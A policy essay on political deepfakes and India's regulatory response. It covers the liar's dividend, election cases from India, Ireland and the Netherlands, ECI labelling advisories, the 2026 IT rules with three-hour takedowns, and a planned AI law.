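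The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a problem in probability. Suppose a voter believes that a share *p* of recordings are fake. A detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine recordings. If a recording passes the detector, the voter should put the chance that it is fake at:

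*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

That chance is the dividend, since it measures how plausible a denial sounds when the recording is genuine. For example, a detector might catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings. If it does not flag a recording, a voter who thinks that 2% of recordings are fake should give a denial about a 0.4% chance of being true. A voter who thinks that half are fake should give it about a 17% chance.

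The harm in this model depends on how common voters believe fakes to be. The low numbers from India in 2024 would therefore protect nobody if the public had heard all year that deepfakes were everywhere, and warnings like Narayanan's could add to the problem they describe. Experiments give this some support. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. An earlier experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, which *Face Deepfakes* (2025) reviews, found that seeing a deepfake lowered people's trust in news even when it did not fully mislead them.

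In five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested what happens when politicians falsely dismiss real scandals as misinformation. The tactic won back support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. It did not lower general trust in the media. The team published these results in 2024, before most people had seen how realistic AI video could get, so video evidence may be getting easier to deny. The situation is different for an Indian politician who denies an audio clip, as Thiagarajan did, because voters cannot see the speaker.

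### The next round

Narayanan's last forecast was that what did not happen in 2024 might happen later. Ireland had a nearly textbook case in October 2025. Days before its presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Few single fakes could do more harm, since this one gave her supporters a reason to stay at home and left little time for a correction. Connolly won with 63% of the vote.

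During the Dutch election the same month, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' far-right Party for Freedom turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Some of the images showed him under arrest. Wilders apologised. Timmermans' alliance lost five seats and Wilders' party lost eleven, but those totals don't show what effect the images had. The case counts against the view that reputation keeps established politicians honest, although the two had not put their names on the page.

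India's next round of elections began with state polls in April and May 2026, and people are already warning about those due in 2027, when Uttar Pradesh is among the states that vote. Garimella and Chauchard's study gives a 2023 baseline for Uttar Pradesh, so repeating it with audio added would show whether AI still makes up only 1% of what people forward. To learn whether AI content changes votes, researchers would also have to ask the same people, before and after, whom they meant to vote for and what they believed.

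## What Narayanan asked for and what India adopted

Narayanan asked for very little. In the March 2024 column he wants "checks and balances" on AI but doesn't say what they should be or who should run them. He also wants voters protected from manipulation of their thinking, and India's leaders to be cautious about a technology he calls "unproven". He gives no task to the Election Commission of India (ECI) or to the social media platforms.

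His other two columns are no more specific. In the 2023 column reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute, he writes that the race to build AGI "perhaps" calls for "more intimate collaboration between states and the technology sector", but that this is "easier said than done". He also raises the idea of halting the most advanced AI development, but says only that it may not be easy. Neither remark is about elections. In August 2024 he called for coordinated action by democracies against disinformation and digital manipulation, according to Vajiram & Ravi.

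Nearly any rule India adopted would count as one of the checks and balances Narayanan wanted, so it is more useful to ask whether India's measures deal with the dangers he described. A columnist's warning can be useful even if it doesn't propose specific regulations.

The government had just tried to make AI companies more cautious. After the row over Gemini's answer about Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told companies to get its "explicit permission" before offering untested AI models to Indian users. The order alarmed AI start-ups, the Reuters Institute reported. The ministry dropped the permission requirement on 15 March 2024, three days before Narayanan's column appeared.

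### Ajay Kumar's list

Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, had published a much more definite plan in February 2024. Kumar, in *A deep threat to election integrity*, proposed that:

- the ECI should monitor posts that are starting to go viral, with technical help from one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, so that platforms can remove fakes before they spread;
- the government should let the ECI give orders directly to platforms;
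- anyone who alters footage should have to declare it, and the law should presume criminal intent if they don't;
- Indian law should reach people abroad who target India;
- as a "brute force" option, the government could restrict the tools that make deepfakes until the election was over.

Kumar argued that direct orders would be fairer as well as faster. At the time, the ECI had to ask the central government to order a takedown, and no deadline applied. He pointed out that the ruling party could time the removal of a fake to suit itself.

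Kumar wanted the proposed rule on intent because prosecutors struggle to prove what a forger meant to do, but it would also require someone who posted an undeclared joke to prove that it was a joke.

The "brute force" option would probably have failed. Kumar had in mind generative adversarial networks, in which one model makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve through the competition. By 2024 many popular generators worked in other ways. Much of the software was also free to download, so people willing to ignore a ban of a few months could have kept using it.

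Kumar thought watermarks were irrelevant to the problem because people share content before checking it during a campaign. India still went on to rely heavily on labels.

### The technology companies' accord

In the same month, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the voluntary accord at Munich. They promised to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections and to respond when it appeared on their services. The accord covered the 2024 elections and had no penalties.

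There is little evidence that the accord achieved much in India. Meta had signed it, and three months later approved most of Ekō's test advertisements. The approvals did not clearly breach the accord, which covered fakes of candidates and officials and false information about how to vote, rather than hateful advertisements in general. But Policy Circle's *AI in elections*, a commentary written before the Bihar state election of 2025, reports that most AI-generated campaign material on Meta's platforms carried no disclaimer.

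India's parties did not promise even that much. The policy researcher Prateek Waghre (2026) recounts in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that 15 organisations and over 200 individuals signed an open letter in February 2024 asking parties to pledge not to make deceptive synthetic media, but no party made the pledge.

### Instructions to the parties

The official measures came in stages, first for parties and later for platforms:

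| Measure | Who must act | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI instruction, May 2024 | Parties | Three hours after notice, to remove fakes | None of its own; existing laws apply |
| ECI advisory, January 2025 | Parties | Label on publication | None of its own |
| ECI advisory, October 2025 | Parties | Label on publication; three hours to remove misleading material from official accounts | None of its own |
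| Amended Information Technology rules, February 2026 | Platforms | Three hours after a government or court order | Possible loss of legal immunity for users' posts |
| AI law, under discussion since October 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The Election Commission of India (ECI) issued the first instruction on 6 May 2024, when two of the general election's seven phases were already over. Waghre traces it to a petition in the Delhi High Court, whose judges asked the ECI to consider the risk from deepfakes. In its press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the commission told parties not to publish deepfakes, to remove any within three hours of learning about them, to warn the party member responsible and to report fake accounts to the platforms. The ECI listed the existing laws on impersonation and misinformation but added no punishment.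 Waghre points out that it did not explain how to notify a party or what counted as notice.

Parties need official approval before they run advertisements on electronic media. But according to the Delhi Chief Electoral Officer's training slides, *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), the ECI does not treat ordinary posts on a party's own account as political advertisements. This leaves another gap, because a deepfake in an ordinary post avoids the approval check.

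Late on the night before Maharashtra voted in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio implicating a rival politician in a scam. BOOM and Logically Facts judged at least three of the clips to be AI-generated. If someone had notified the party at once and it had complied with the instruction, the clips would have been removed before polling stations opened. Waghre found no public evidence that the ECI acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

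By then the ECI had turned to labels, asking parties in January 2025 to use them on synthetic campaign material. On 24 October 2025, shortly before Bihar voted, it specified how. The text quoted by LatestLY (2025) calls for a label such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content" covering at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. On a video 1,920 pixels tall, a full-width label would be 192 pixels high. A 30-second recording would need a three-second announcement, which anyone sharing the clip can trim off.

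The October advisory also says parties must not publish or forward content that uses a person's face or voice without consent in a way likely to deceive voters, Deccan Herald reported. They must name whoever made their synthetic material and keep records that the ECI can inspect. The advisory applies to every election "until further orders", according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). Media India Group's *ECI warning on AI deepfakes highlights rising use during polls* (2025) describes it as non-binding, though the ECI had hinted that repeat offenders could later face penalties.

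### The 2026 rules for platforms

The measure with real legal force came from the government, when the ministry amended the Information Technology rules of 2021 on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Under Indian law, platforms must follow these rules to keep safe harbour, their immunity from liability for what their users post.

The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images and video that AI has created or altered so that they appear real. Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026) lists routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work as exempt. AI-written text falls outside the definition, so rumours written by a chatbot need no label, although the authorities can still order platforms to remove unlawful text.

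Platforms must label synthetic material and must not let anyone remove the label or its hidden data, according to *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026) by the state broadcaster's News On AIR. The largest platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. When a court or the government orders a removal, a platform has three hours to comply, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can become liable for the deepfake, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026).

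The ministry's draft included the same 10% label as the ECI's advisory, but the final rules require only a "prominent" one. The advisory, unlike the rules, carries no penalty.

Three hours is fast for a bureaucracy, but a popular video can spread widely in that time. If a clip's audience doubled every 30 minutes, it would grow 64-fold (2⁶) between the order and the deadline, from 1,000 people to 64,000, for example. Half of them would have seen the clip in the last 30 minutes, so a platform that acted half an hour early would halve the total.

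The old limit would have been useless against such a clip, because at that rate the clip would pass 970 million viewers, the size of India's electoral roll, in about ten hours. Real clips slow down long before that, as they run out of new people to reach. But the deadline is counted only from the order. If officials need six hours to notice the clip and write the order, the clip can double 12 times before the order, twice as many times as the deadline allows after it. Kumar's idea of watching for posts that are about to go viral would address this earlier delay, but nothing in the amended rules does.

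None of these measures limits micro-targeting either, although Narayanan named it alongside deepfakes. A party can make a promise to 300 farmers in a video that nobody else sees, and it complies with every rule if the video is labelled and made with the speaker's consent. Policy Circle notes that the ECI cannot make platforms share data on how they target political messages.

### Enforcement in the 2026 state elections

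The April and May 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry were the first large group held under both the detailed labels and the new rules. The Election Commission of India said in another press note, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), that platforms, too, had three hours after receiving notice to act on misleading AI content.

Officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts and links since 15 March, or roughly 310 a day, according to a summary of the same note by SCC Online (2026), a legal news service. But "acted on" covers removals, police reports, clarifications and rebuttals, so some of the posts may have stayed up with an official denial published elsewhere. The total also includes unlawful posts of every kind, and the ECI did not say how many involved AI or how quickly officials acted.

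The Tribune's *Action taken against 11K posts over ‘unlawful’ claims* adds that the public had filed 323,099 complaints through C-Vigil, the ECI's complaints app. People use the app to report all kinds of campaign violations, including cash and liquor for voters, so the total is a poor measure of complaints about deepfakes.

Outside monitors were more critical. Fact-checkers at The Quint, an Indian news site, found at least 19 AI-generated election videos between January and April, some of them on official party accounts. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them. In Assam, a Netherlands-based campaign group, the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, counted 432 posts that were probably AI-generated, with 45.4 million views. It also listed 119 alleged breaches of the campaign code and said nobody had acted on them. The group has its own political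 concerns and method of detecting AI, so its figures warrant some caution.

These findings are consistent with the ECI's, since officials could have dealt with 11,000 posts and missed all of these. The ECI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing which posts it acted on, how long each case took and what happened to each post.

### Objections and replies

Private WhatsApp messages largely escape the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists messaging services within the scope of the ministry's guidance on the rules, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It therefore can't scan them for deepfakes, and officials can't order the removal of something they have never seen. A label printed across a video, however, stays on it when someone forwards it.

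WhatsApp can also slow a message's spread without reading it, and already lets people forward a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. If that limit made the imaginary clip's audience double every hour instead of every half-hour, the audience would grow eightfold in three hours instead of 64-fold. Such limits look more promising than takedown orders for private messages.

A second complaint, made by Policy Circle, is that the ECI cannot penalise platforms and has to rely on their cooperation. But the Constitution gives the ECI control over the conduct of elections, and in April 2024 it directed X to take down several posts. Since February 2026 platforms have also risked losing safe harbour, which weakens the objection considerably. That threat depends on government and court orders, though, so Kumar's worry that a ruling party could choose when to use it still applies.

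Waghre doubts that the ECI has the will to act even where it has the legal power. Opposition parties accuse the ECI of favouring the BJP, which the commission disputes. The Maharashtra clips give Waghre's doubt some support, because the ECI needed no new power over platforms to tell a party publicly to delete its own posts.

Quick takedowns may also remove satire and criticism. A platform with three hours to decide has a strong reason to delete first, because it could lose its immunity by keeping an unlawful post and risks little by deleting a lawful one. The authorities don't always tolerate satire, either. When an AI video of Mamata Banerjee dancing circulated in 2024, police in Kolkata threatened people who shared it, while Modi praised a similar video of himself. Earlier that year, the government ordered X to suspend accounts covering farmers' protests. X complied but said publicly that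 it disagreed.

The government says on its Digital India site that safeguards in force since 15 November 2025 make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Only senior officials can issue the orders, and they have to give reasons. Courts also offer some protection. In September 2024, after a challenge by the comedian Kunal Kamra and others, the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment that let a government unit decide which reports about the government were false. But a court case takes months, and a satirist who wins after polling day has missed the chance to reach people before they vote. The exemptions Rediff lists don't include satire, and adding it would be an easy improvement.

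Finally, a forger who wants to deceive voters won't label the forgery, and The Quint's findings suggest that many parties don't label their AI content either. Labels could even help a liar if viewers start to assume that anything unlabelled is real. The best reply is that most political deepfakes in India have come from known campaigns with reputations to protect, and a label would tell voters that a call from their local representative is a recording made by software. For other deepfakes, platforms would have to detect what users don't declare, and detection tools still miss a good deal.

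### The plan for an AI law

On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised that a consultation paper on regulating AI would be out within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he named deepfakes as a main concern and said legislation would have to work with technology in a "techno-legal solution". He also wanted industry to take the main responsibility. That is closer to the collaboration Narayanan had tentatively suggested than a three-hour order is.

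Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) pointed out that only months earlier the government had said it did not need a general AI law at that stage.

The paper did not appear on time. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A bill would take months more after any consultation, so Uttar Pradesh and the other states with elections due in early 2027 will probably vote under India's existing rules.
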